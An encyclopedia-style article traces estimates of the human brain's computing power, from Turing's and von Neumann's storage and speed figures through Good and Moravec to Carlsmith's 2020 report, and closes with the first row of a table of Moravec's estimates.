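# Estimates of the Human Brain's Computing Power, from von Neumann to the 2020s

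## What a brain compute estimate measures

A brain compute estimate gives the number of elementary computing steps per second that a computer would need to do what a human brain does, or to simulate one. Mathematicians, roboticists and futurists have produced such estimates since the 1940s, and people who forecast artificial intelligence (AI) still rely on them. AI Impacts (2015), a research project on the long-term development of AI, collected published estimates on a page called *Brain performance in FLOPS* and found that they ranged from 10¹² to 10²⁸ steps per second, a spread of sixteen orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

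Part of the wide gap between estimates comes from disagreement about how many connections the brain has and how active they are. That disagreement accounts for at most about five orders of magnitude. Most of the rest arises because researchers counted different things as a step and had different tasks in mind for the computer.

### Neurons, synapses and impulses

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A neuron receives signals on branching extensions called dendrites. When the voltage across its outer membrane passes a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical impulse, or spike, down a long fibre called the axon. The axon meets other neurons at junctions called synapses. An impulse that reaches a synapse can trigger the release of a chemical, which raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength, or weight. Estimates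 of the brain's computing power usually start from the number of neurons, the number of synapses per neuron, and the firing rate, which is the number of impulses a neuron sends per second.

The standard count is 86 billion neurons, about 16 billion of them in the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer, according to the review *The uniqueness of the human brain*. The 86 billion comes from a 2009 study of four men's brains. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the Oxford mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) pointed out that four brains are too few to give a precise average, with a 95% confidence interval of 73 to 99 billion. The only other count he could find used the same technique on five elderly women and averaged 67 billion. Counts for the nine brains range from 62 to 95 billion. Roberto Lent, whose group made the second count, defended the familiar figure in *Yes, the human brain has around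 86 billion neurons* (Lent, 2025). The disagreement hardly matters for estimates of computing power, because the counts differ by less than a factor of two.

Synapses are harder to count. Only an electron microscope can show them, and they start to decay soon after death. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, gives 1,000 to 10,000 synapses per neuron and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in total. The "roughly 100 trillion" in Scientific American's *The 10 Most Mind-Blowing Discoveries About the Brain in 2025* (2025) is at the bottom of that range. The total can also depend on the counting method. *On human nanoscale synaptome* multiplies neurons by synapses per neuron, then halves the product to avoid counting each synapse twice, since every synapse joins two neurons. Halving is correct only if the per-neuron figure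 includes both incoming and outgoing synapses.

Many older estimates look weakest in their assumed firing rates. Some neurons can fire more than 100 times per second, and several authors took 100 as the average, but recordings from living animals mostly fall between 0.01 and 10. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie also calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 impulses per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Carlsmith gives this energy evidence the most weight and settles on 0.1 to 1 impulse per second. He allows that 10 is possible, though Lennie's estimate would then have to be off by a factor of 10 to 100.

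### Operations and their units

Brains do no arithmetic on stored numbers, so any figure in a computer's units is a translation, as *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) points out. An "operation" is simply whatever step an author chooses to treat as elementary, and a single step in one analysis may break down into thousands in another. The literature uses several units:

- FLOP/s, floating point operations per second. One floating point operation (FLOP) is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored with a movable decimal point, as in scientific notation.
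- MIPS, million instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed. An instruction may be a piece of arithmetic, but it may also fetch a number from memory or compare two values.
- Synaptic operations per second. One synaptic operation is the processing of one impulse arriving at one synapse.
- Bits per second, a measure of information, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice. It gives the amount of information passing through a system, which is a different thing from the work the system does on it.
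- TEPS, traversed edges per second, which measures how fast a computer can follow links through a large network of data and so how fast it moves information between its parts.

These units have no fixed conversion rate, not even MIPS and FLOP/s, which look easiest to convert because both describe real machines. In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom compared the two across several decades of computers. They found that MIPS and FLOP/s rise together, but that the ratio between them varies by at least two orders of magnitude from machine to machine. An early computer might need several instructions for one multiplication, while a later one can do several multiplications at once. The roadmap's table of other people's brain estimates mixes FLOP/s with bits per second, MIPS and synaptic operations per second, because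 Sandberg and Bostrom converted the units only "whenever possible".

Converting from bits requires a larger assumption. Robert Freitas, a writer on nanotechnology, assumed in 1996 that the brain has 10¹⁰ neurons with 1,000 synapses each, firing 10 times per second, which he took to mean 10¹⁴ bits per second. He then divided by 64, because large supercomputers of the day worked on 64-bit numbers, and got about 10¹² FLOP/s. Counting one FLOP for each impulse at each synapse would have given 10¹⁴ FLOP/s from the same biological figures. It is also easy to confuse bits with states. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), a paper on the computing capacity of whole civilisations, gives each synapse roughly 4.7 distinguishable states. Carlsmith reports the same measurement as 4.7 bits, which would mean about 26 states.

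AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* estimates that the human brain performs between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight supercomputers for which AI Impacts had both TEPS and FLOP/s figures performed a median of 1.9 billion TEPS per trillion FLOP/s. If the brain had the same ratio, it would perform between about 10¹⁶ and 3.4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. That assumption is the weak point, because AI Impacts says it has not investigated how similar the ratios are likely to be, and there is some reason to think they differ. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* cites work that attributes about 95% of the energy neurons use to communication, and a machine that communicates a lot for each calculation would perform fewer FLOP/s than this conversion implies.

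### The multiplication estimate

The commonest way to get a number is to multiply:

operations per second = neurons × synapses per neuron × impulses per second × operations per impulse

The product of the first two terms is the number of synapses. Multiplying it by the firing rate gives synaptic operations per second, and the last term converts those into the computer's units. The formula gives very different answers for two sets of inputs, both of a kind that serious authors have used.

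| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10¹⁰ | 10¹¹ |
| Synapses per neuron | 10³ | 10⁴ |
| Impulses per second | 1 | 100 |
| Operations per impulse | 1 | 10 |
| Operations per second | 10¹³ | 10¹⁸ |

No input differs by more than a factor of 100, but the products differ by a factor of 100,000. Errors in the inputs multiply together, and here one column happens to have all the low choices and the other all the high ones.

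On current evidence, ten billion neurons is too few for a whole brain, though about right for the cortex alone, and 100 impulses per second is almost certainly too many. Carlsmith's inputs of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses and 0.1 to 1 impulse per second give 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synaptic operations per second. Measurement helps much less with the last term, the amount of computation each synaptic operation represents, because that depends on how much of what happens at a synapse matters.

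The argument for counting a single operation starts from the fact that an impulse is all-or-nothing. Its immediate effect is to shift the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount set by the weight of the synapse, so a computer can reproduce the effect by adding one number to another. Carlsmith guesses that 8 bits of precision would be enough, compared with 32 for a standard FLOP. The objection is that the voltage change unfolds over time, and its time course can affect whether and when the receiving neuron fires. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed at least 40 FLOPs for the 20-millisecond response. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, at one point allowed 1,000 calculations per impulse to cover interactions between signals in the dendrites. Carlsmith spoke to experts who thought that a model could summarise the time course with little computation or leave it out, and to others who were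 less sure. Experiments have not settled the question, partly because no one can yet record from or stimulate all of a neuron's synapses at once.

The formula also assumes that a synapse needs no computation while no impulse is arriving. Many simulation programs instead update every synapse at every tick of a simulated clock. At one tick per millisecond, 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates per second, a figure that must still be multiplied by the number of operations per update. At Carlsmith's firing rates, only one update in 1,000 to 10,000 would have an impulse to process. So two people could agree on every biological fact and on the number of operations per update, and still produce estimates three or four orders of magnitude apart because they assume differently organised programs.

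Many published figures come from this one formula, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because an error in the basic approach would affect them all. Carlsmith lists nine estimates of this type, from about 10¹² to 10¹⁷, and traces most of the variation to synapse counts and firing rates.

Multiplying is the simplest form of what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. He also describes three other methods. The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, such as the retina, and scales the computation required up to the whole brain. The limit method sets an upper bound by dividing the brain's energy supply by the least energy that physics allows for one step of computation. The communication method infers computing power from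 how much information moves within the brain, as AI Impacts did with TEPS.

### Simulating a brain and matching its performance

The methods can also estimate two different quantities, and authors have not always said which they meant. One is the computation needed to simulate the brain's neurons, synapses and perhaps smaller parts as they change over time. The other is the computation needed to do the same tasks as a brain, by any method.

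Sandberg and Bostrom draw a related distinction between an emulation, which reproduces a system's internal causal workings at some chosen level of detail, and a simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. (Many other authors use "simulation" for any working model of neurons.) *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would most likely make something up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it was missing.

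Carlsmith asks how much computing power is enough to match the brain's performance, and he explains the brain's role in answering this with an analogy. Suppose a builder wants to know whether she has enough bricks to bridge a river, and the only existing bridge is made of steel. She can work out how many bricks could replace that steel and may conclude that 100,000 are enough, but this doesn't tell her the minimum. Similarly, a sound estimate based on the brain's mechanisms shows that a certain number of FLOP/s is enough for the brain's tasks, though a more efficient program might need far fewer. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on the report, expected the brain's methods to be close to as efficient as possible for at least some tasks, which would put the estimate nearer the minimum. Carlsmith did not investigate that claim.

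A faithful simulation of a brain would also match its performance, so the computing power needed for simulation is an upper limit on the computing power needed to match the brain. The power needed to match it sets no such limit on simulation, whose requirements can grow almost without end as the modeller adds smaller parts. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that more than 10²¹ is needed. For emulation, Sandberg and Bostrom give 10¹⁸, 10²² and 10²⁵ FLOP/s at the three levels of detail that their workshop participants found most plausible. The earlier estimates in their table don't all measure the same thing. The lowest, 10¹², scales up the work of the retina, and the highest, 10²⁸, treats the states of protein filaments inside cells as bits.

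A computer with enough FLOP/s could still fail at either job. Carlsmith assumes in his estimates that memory and data transfer speed are ample, but warns that in practice they often run short before processing speed does. Zanichelli and colleagues report that memory capacity and the connections between chips now limit simulations on the scale of a mammal's brain more than raw processing speed does. Matching the brain's performance also takes the right software, and the computation needed to create that software is separate and much larger. ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOPs to classify one image, while training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times as many.

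## Counting parts and memory: Turing, the cyberneticists and von Neumann, 1945–1958

The first estimates of the brain as a computer counted its parts and estimated how much information it could store. Early computer designers had good reason to think about storage. Von Neumann (1958) pointed out in *The Computer & the Brain* that ENIAC, an American computer from 1945, contained 22,000 vacuum tubes (the electronic switches of the time) but could hold only a few dozen ten-digit numbers in its fast memory.

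Between 1947 and 1958 the mathematicians Alan Turing and John von Neumann each estimated how much the brain can store, and von Neumann also compared neurons with electronic parts for speed, size and power. Neither gave a figure for the brain's operations per second in these works. However, von Neumann once multiplied a number of parts by a rate of action in a calculation about errors, and multiplying those two inputs gives 10¹⁴ actions a second.

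### Turing on the brain's storage

After the Second World War Turing designed a computer, the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), at Britain's National Physical Laboratory. His employers wanted a machine for the country's calculations, but Turing was more interested in producing "models of the action of the brain" (quoted in Copeland and Proudfoot's *Alan Turing, Father of the Modern Computer*). He lectured on the ACE to the London Mathematical Society, and the typescript, *AMT/B/1* in the Turing Archive, is dated 20 February 1947. In the lecture, as quoted in kube-dojo's online chapter *The Imitation Game*, he put the brain's memory at "about ten thousand million binary digits", or 10¹⁰ bits. The ACE's main store, mercury-filled tubes that held digits as pulses of sound, had room for about 200,000, so on those figures the brain had about 50,000 times the machine's storage.

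Three years later Turing (1950) wrote in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that estimates of the brain's storage capacity varied from 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ bits. He didn't say who had made them, and he favoured the lower values without arguing for them. He defined a machine's storage capacity as the base-two logarithm of the number of states it can be in, which for a computer is roughly the number of bits it can hold. The computer then running at Manchester had a capacity of about 165,000 bits. The same paper introduced the imitation game, in which a machine answers typed questions and tries to pass for a human.

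Turing thought the brain probably used most of its memory to keep visual impressions, and only a very small fraction for higher kinds of thinking. He said he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play the imitation game well, at least against a blind man. For comparison, he put the eleventh edition of the Encyclopaedia Britannica at 2 × 10⁹ bits. He considered a store of 10⁷ bits practicable with 1950 techniques.

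Turing produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so he reckoned that sixty people working steadily for fifty years might write the whole program, about 10⁹ digits. He wanted a quicker method, so he proposed writing a simple program resembling a child's mind, which people could then educate.

Turing worried much less about speed. He thought computers probably did not need to be faster, because the parts that corresponded to nerve cells already worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells, which he called a "margin of safety". But a thousandfold speed advantage only makes up for having a thousandth as many parts, and the computers of the day had roughly a millionth as many parts as the brain has neurons. His conclusion therefore depends heavily on his belief that thinking uses only a small fraction of the brain.

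### Neurons against vacuum tubes

The figure of a millionth comes from counts that von Neumann gave in September 1948 at the Hixon Symposium, a conference on the brain and behaviour in Pasadena. He was one of the mathematicians, engineers and physiologists who developed cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. His lecture, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, put the number of neurons in the central nervous system at about 10¹⁰. Computing machines had a few times 10³ or 10⁴ elements, and no artificial system had more than about 10⁶ parts, counted in a comparable way.

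For computers he also counted steps. A ten-digit decimal number takes about 30 binary digits, so multiplying two ten-digit numbers takes about 30 × 30, or roughly 1,000, elementary steps, each multiplying one binary digit by another. A problem worth giving to a fast computer needed about a million such ten-digit multiplications, or about 10⁹ elementary steps. His opening comparison with the brain was based on the number of parts.

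Von Neumann made a fuller comparison in 1955 and 1956, in lectures he wrote for Yale University but was too ill with cancer to deliver. Yale University Press published the unfinished manuscript in 1958, after his death, as *The Computer & the Brain*.

To compare speeds, von Neumann had to decide what counts as a neuron's reaction time. An impulse arriving at a synapse can set off a new one within a few ten-thousandths of a second, but the neuron then needs time to recover before it can respond normally to another stimulus. He put the whole cycle at about 1.5 × 10⁻² seconds. He considered this longer time more significant because it determines how soon a part can be used again, and he included recovery in his figures for tubes and transistors too. To compare sizes, he divided the brain's volume of about a litre by 10¹⁰ neurons and compared the result with the space that a few thousand tubes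 or transistors took up in a real machine. He did the same for power, putting the brain's consumption at about 10 watts.

| Quantity | Neuron | Tube or transistor | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per action, including recovery | 1.5 × 10⁻² seconds | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ seconds | Artificial parts, by 10⁴ to 10⁵ |
| Volume per part | 10⁻⁷ cm³ | 10 to 100 cm³ | Neurons, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |
| Power per part | 10⁻⁹ watts | 5 to 10 watts (tube), as little as 0.1 watts (transistor) | Neurons, by 10⁸ to 10⁹ |

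The ranges are rounded. By his figures, a neuron uses almost 10¹⁰ times less power than a vacuum tube and 10⁸ times less than a transistor.

Von Neumann then divided the advantage in size by the disadvantage in speed and got about 10⁴. In a given volume, or with a given amount of power, neurons could perform about 10,000 times as many actions per second as tubes or transistors. This ratio measures efficiency and doesn't compare a whole brain with a whole computer. The essay *Von Neumann on the brain* reports that his work gave energies of 10⁻³ ergs for a neuron and 10² ergs for an artificial part. If these are energies per action, neurons were 10⁵ times as energy-efficient, which agrees fairly well with 10⁴ for estimates this rough.

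The ratios soon went out of date, because they described the electronics of the 1950s. In a foreword to the 2000 edition, the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland noted that the neuron's size advantage over chip components had disappeared, at least in two dimensions. They estimated that electronics' speed advantage over neurons had grown to a factor of nearly 10⁷, since desktop computers then performed about 10⁹ basic operations a second.

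Von Neumann also thought that nerves, which signal a quantity by how often they fire, could convey it to only two or three decimal places, while a computer doing comparably complicated work would need ten or twelve. Two or three decimal places are about 7 to 10 bits, a range that includes Carlsmith's guess of 8.

### A rate for the whole brain

A single total for computing power treats many slow parts as interchangeable with a few fast ones. Von Neumann warned that they often are not, because some steps need the results of earlier steps and so cannot happen at the same time. He expected the brain to do many things at once in short chains of steps, citing the retina, which reorganises an image in only three successive synapses.

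The book gives enough numbers to estimate the brain's total actions per second, although von Neumann did not do the multiplication there. A neuron with a cycle of 1.5 × 10⁻² seconds can respond normally about 67 times a second, and he wrote that nerves signalling quantities usually fire between 50 and 200 times a second. At 100 actions a second, 10¹⁰ neurons would perform 10¹² actions a second. He also argued that if a neuron responds to particular combinations of its synapses, the proper count of active parts is presumably the number of synapses, which would raise the total by a factor "like 10 to 100", to between 10¹³ and 10¹⁴ actions a second. These figures assume that every neuron is firing fast, so they are closer to a maximum than to an average.

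An average is implicit in the lectures that von Neumann gave in 1952 and published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics*, where he asked how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One of his answers was multiplexing, which replaces every wire with a bundle of N wires and every part with a network of many copies. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each logical step, another stage pushes the bundle back towards one of the two extremes.

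The chance of a malfunction falls steeply as the bundle grows. Von Neumann assumed that each part fails once in 200 actions. He calculated that malfunctions would occur in about 3 of every 100 operations with 1,000 wires in a bundle, and in about 1.6 of every 10¹⁰ with 10,000 wires.

To work out how big the bundles had to be, he needed to know how many actions a system performs between acceptable errors. His first example was a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes, each acting once every 5 microseconds, that should run for eight hours without a mistake. It would perform 1.4 × 10¹³ actions in that time and need bundles of about 14,000 wires.

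His second example was the human nervous system. He started from the usual 10¹⁰ neurons, said that this might be somewhat low, and added that synaptic endings and other independent sub-units might raise the count "perhaps a few hundred times". He settled on 10¹³ basic parts. A neuron could act up to 200 times a second, but he called this abnormally high and took 10 as an average "in the absence of better information". People do not ordinarily observe serious errors of this kind, so he allowed one every 10,000 years. His product was

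10¹³ parts × 10 actions per second × 10,000 years = 3.2 × 10²⁵ actions,

which requires bundles of about 28,000 wires. Without the 10,000 years, the same inputs give 10¹⁴ actions per second, a figure that he did not print. The 2,500-tube computer performed 5 × 10⁸ a second on the same basis, so the brain would be 200,000 times faster.

Von Neumann's 10¹⁴ falls in the middle of Carlsmith's range for synaptic operations per second, but only because two errors roughly cancel. His synapse count was 10 to 100 times too low by current estimates, and his firing rate was 10 to 100 times too high. He also had little reason to refine either number. When he replaced 10,000 years with six months, which cuts the number of actions by a factor of 20,000, the bundles shrank only from 28,000 wires to 23,000. His calculation therefore lends little support to any particular rate.

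His actions are also much smaller units than FLOPs. He reckoned in 1948 that a ten-digit multiplication takes about 1,000 elementary steps, so a machine performing 10¹⁴ steps a second could do about 10¹¹ multiplications a second. The rate falls further if the brain uses multiplexing. Von Neumann pointed out that most of the parts would then be copies, and that the number of parts in his calculation should be divided by 28,000. Dividing the rate by the same factor leaves about 4 × 10⁹ dependable steps a second, only about seven times as many as the 2,500-tube computer performed.

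Von Neumann doubted that the brain used multiplexing. It followed a fixed plan "too slavishly", he wrote, while the nervous system seemed more flexible and mixed all-or-nothing impulses with chemical processes that vary continuously. He did see some similarities, since nerves are bundles of fibres and the nervous system contains pools of neurons that might restore a signal. Another problem was that multiplexing fails, however large the bundles, if each part goes wrong more than about 1% of the time. The neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch, who had modelled neurons as logical switches with Walter Pitts, recalled about ten years later in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy with the result because it required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain.

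Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was more favourable. In *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, Shannon (1958) wrote that replacing each part with 60,000 would reduce the chance of error to 10⁻²⁰, so that a machine with the complexity and speed of the brain could run for a hundred years with about one error. He gave no rate, but his statement implies about 10²⁰ steps in a century, or 3 × 10¹⁰ a second. That is about eight times the corrected rate from von Neumann's inputs and 1/3,000 of the uncorrected one.

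### The memory of 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits

Von Neumann's best-known number for the brain is an estimate of its memory. He acknowledged that nobody knew where in the nervous system the memory was, or even whether it was a separate organ. He listed several ways the brain might store information: neurons might become easier to fire with frequent use, connections might strengthen or decay, genes might hold information, and groups of neurons might excite one another in a loop. Since he could not count the storage elements, he estimated how much information comes in and assumed that the brain keeps it.

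In *The Computer & the Brain* he took a standard receptor, a neuron that responds to something other than impulses from other neurons, such as light or pressure. It seemed to accept about 14 distinct yes-or-no impressions a second, which he counted as 14 bits. He treated all 10¹⁰ nerve cells as receptors and took a lifetime to be 60 years, or about 2 × 10⁹ seconds:

14 bits per second × 10¹⁰ cells × 2 × 10⁹ seconds = 2.8 × 10²⁰ bits.

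The result assumes that the brain never truly forgets anything. Von Neumann wrote that there was "some evidence" for this, which he didn't describe, and that old impressions might leave the centre of attention without being erased. Treating every neuron as a receptor also inflates the total, because most neurons receive their signals from other neurons. Counting a separate bit for each impression inflates it further, because much of what a person sees at one moment repeats what they saw a moment before.

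Von Neumann compared the result with computers, whose memories then held 10⁵ to 10⁶ bits. He thought the brain's advantage over the machine was not unreasonably larger in memory than in the number of active parts. His own figures make this hard to accept. The brain had about 10⁶ times as many active parts as a machine of 10⁴ elements, or up to 10⁸ times as many if synapses are counted instead of neurons, while its estimated memory was 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ times as large. A computer of the time had 10 to 100 bits of memory per active element, whereas his estimate implies 28 billion bits per neuron.

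Kurzweil disputed the estimate in his foreword to the 2012 edition. He argued that people keep only a very small fraction of their experiences and store them as sequences of high-level patterns, not as anything like a video recording. To illustrate, he suggested trying to recall the fifth person one met on a recent walk. He also wrote that fourteen inputs per neuron per second was too low by at least three orders of magnitude. But von Neumann's figure counted the impressions that a receptor registers, and the number of impulses reaching a neuron through all its synapses would naturally be much larger.

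The computer scientist Ralph Merkle went further in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (1988), describing von Neumann's 10²⁰ bits as an early estimate of all the nerve impulses conducted in the brain during a lifetime. Von Neumann had estimated the memory needed to keep all incoming impressions. The mistake is hard to spot because the two totals are so close. If 10¹⁰ neurons fire 10 times a second, the average von Neumann assumed in 1952, they produce 2 × 10²⁰ impulses in 60 years. Shannon's 10²⁰ steps in a century come from another calculation. Almost any lifetime total for ten billion neurons, each doing something a few times a second, will be near 10²⁰.

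The difference matters to anyone who wants to derive a rate of computation from the number. Dividing 2.8 × 10²⁰ by the seconds in a lifetime gives 1.4 × 10¹¹ per second. Under Merkle's reading, this is the total number of times the brain's neurons fire each second, and multiplying it by the number of synapses per neuron would give synaptic operations per second. In von Neumann's account it is the number of bits arriving each second, so that multiplication would be meaningless.

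Merkle thought that von Neumann's figure of 10²⁰ bits was almost certainly too high, and he saw a downward trend in estimates of memory since then. Later estimates assumed 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ synapses holding a few bits each, and in 1986 the psychologist Thomas Landauer derived a figure of roughly 10⁹ bits from memory tests. The trend depends on starting with von Neumann, because Turing's estimate of 10¹⁰ bits, made eleven years before *The Computer & the Brain*, is within a factor of ten of Landauer's.

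## Good and Moravec: estimating raw computing power, 1965–1998

Turing thought that the computers of 1950 were probably fast enough to imitate a person and that the harder job was writing the program. Two later researchers paid more attention to processing power. I. J. Good, a British statistician and former Bletchley Park codebreaker, worked out roughly what an artificial brain might cost. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated how many instructions per second would match a brain, then extended the historical fall in computer prices to predict when people could afford a computer that fast.

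### Good's ultraintelligent machine

In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) guessed that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978. He based his estimate of their cost on 10¹⁰ neurons in the cerebral cortex, but said this estimate might be too high because electronic parts would soon work about a million times as fast as neurons.

Good gave more numbers in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth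 century.

Good estimated that simulating a whole brain would cost about a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron. He doubted that anyone would spend more than about £100 million. Storage worried him much less than it had worried the computer designers of the 1940s. He wrote that a person could learn at most ten million statements in a lifetime and that a machine could already hold that many, but the hard part was finding the right one quickly.

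Good gave enough information to estimate the brain's operations per second but did not do the calculation himself. He put the cortex at five billion neurons and expected large computers to reach a billion pulses a second by 1980, a million times faster than the brain. These figures imply about 1,000 pulses a second for each neuron and 5 × 10¹² a second for the cortex. Matching the neurons would take 5,000 electronic parts working constantly at a billion pulses a second, and matching the synapses would take millions. Computers of the 1960s used only a small proportion of their parts at any moment, so Good concluded that an ultraintelligent machine would probably need to be "ultraparallel". He wasn't certain, because neurons are unreliable and the brain might perform far more operations than a computer made of reliable parts would need. Von Neumann's work on multiplexing had also raised this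 possibility.

### A million PDP-10s

Moravec began estimating the brain's computing power as a student at Stanford in the early 1970s, while he was trying to make a computer see. His programs took several minutes to process each frame from a television camera. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that his adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, believed existing computers were powerful enough and the field needed theoretical breakthroughs. Moravec disagreed and tried to work out how much more power they needed. In 1974 he compared the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits and got about 10¹² operations per second.

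Moravec (1976), in *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence*, compared the brain with the PDP-10, the standard computer in AI laboratories, in two ways, starting with vision. The optic nerve has a million fibres, so he treated an image as a million points. He estimated that the visual cortex was a thousand times as thick as the layer of neurons that performs one simple operation on an image, such as detecting edges. At about ten images a second, the visual system would perform 10,000 whole-image operations a second. A carefully written program on a PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so the visual system was 1.6 million times faster. Moravec lowered this to about 100,000 because a program need not apply every operation to every part of every picture. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978), he added that vision took up about a tenth of the brain, so the whole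 brain was equivalent to about a million PDP-10s.

For his second comparison, Moravec measured how many different states a system could move to. If it can reach N equally likely states in t seconds, its power is log₂N / t bits per second. A PDP-10 carried out one of 2⁵ instructions every microsecond, using one of 2⁴ registers and one of 2¹⁸ memory locations, which comes to 27 bits per microsecond. Many sequences of instructions lead to the same result, so Moravec reduced the machine's rate to about 10⁷ bits per second. He assumed that the brain had 40 billion neurons and that each could switch between firing and not firing a thousand times a second, which gives 4 × 10¹³ bits per second. The ratio is about four million, but Moravec gave it as about a million.

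The two answers agree, but the second provides little independent support. Moravec assumed that every neuron changed state each millisecond, though neurons typically fire hundreds or thousands of times less often, and he left out synapses. His answer also depends on how much the programmer can change the machine. He noted that if engineers could rewire a machine's 100,000 components for each task, its power would rise to about 10¹² bits per second, one-fortieth of the brain's. The million-fold gap therefore applies to a general-purpose computer running a program.

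A PDP-10 carried out roughly a million instructions a second (1 MIPS), so a million of them would match Moravec's 1974 estimate of 10¹² a second. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in the next five years and tenfold in the five after that, so that a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million PDP-10s by about 1986. Prices fell more slowly. In his 1998 table of computer prices, the best value of 1986 is a $500 personal computer running at about 0.5 MIPS. A million dollars' worth would have provided about 1,000 MIPS, a thousandth of what he had predicted.

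McCarthy responded within weeks in *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976). He doubted that the ideas of the time would produce human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and he thought existing computers might achieve it if programmed well enough. But he allowed that the shortest path to AI might well include Moravec's million-fold increase.

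McCarthy also proposed a test. On Moravec's figures, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or less than two days, to process one image fully. Moravec had already used several times that much computer time, so McCarthy said he should be able to demonstrate the brute-force solution on a single picture. If nobody could, the obstacle was knowing what to compute. Moravec's best answer, in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976, revised 1978), was in effect that a slow computer also slows the discovery of the right program. He often had to process dozens of images to find out whether a change to his program had helped, which already took hours. Many promising ideas would have slowed the program by another factor of 10 or 100, so he could not reasonably try them.

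### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's later and better-known estimates use the functional method, scaling up from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave it about 100 million neurons. Light-sensitive cells pass signals through intermediate layers to about a million ganglion cells, whose fibres form the optic nerve. Each ganglion cell reports differences in light, across space or over time, in its own patch of the image. The retina thus detects edges and motion at a million places, about ten times a second. A robot vision program needed about 100 instructions for one such detection, so matching the retina takes

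1,000,000 places × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.

The brain's volume is about 1,500 cubic centimetres, which Moravec took to be 100,000 times that of the retina. Multiplying the retina's 1,000 MIPS by this ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second. He also scaled by weight, in a passage quoted in Foresight Institute's *early retirement how soon*. The retina's processing circuitry weighs 0.02 grams and the brain 75,000 times as much, which gives 75 million MIPS, rounded up to 100 million. The retina's size is uncertain, and the dimensions in the 1998 paper, less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, allow a ratio as low as 30,000. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the scaling "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

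Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ instructions per second allows only 1,000 per neuron in a brain of 100 billion neurons. He said this was probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 precisely timed impulses a second. He was instead estimating the computing power needed to run efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons.

Moravec offered two checks on his estimate. One used IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 and examined 200 million positions a second. Programs on ordinary computers needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to a 3-million-MIPS computer, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov's brain was about one-thirtieth as efficient at chess as a machine built for it. But nobody had measured that efficiency, and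 a tenth or a hundredth would have seemed just as plausible, so the comparison could not rule out even a tenfold error in his figure.

The other check used memory. At one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, the brain would hold 100 million megabytes. Computers usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, which again gives 100 million MIPS. This check works only if brains have the same ratio of memory to speed as popular computers.

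In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had put the whole brain at 10¹³ operations per second, although he already had the figure of 10⁹ for the retina. According to his 2004 account, he first scaled up by the number of neurons and later switched to volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones. The 1988 result implies that the brain has 10,000 times the computing power of the retina. With the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 10¹¹ for the brain and 10⁸ for the retina, the ratio would be only 1,000 and the total 10¹². Ralph Merkle also scaled up from the retina by neuron count in *Brain limits*, and his range of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ includes both totals.

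| Year | How Moravec got the figure | Operations per second | When he expected the computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Switching operations | 10¹² | About ten years, for a few billion dollars |
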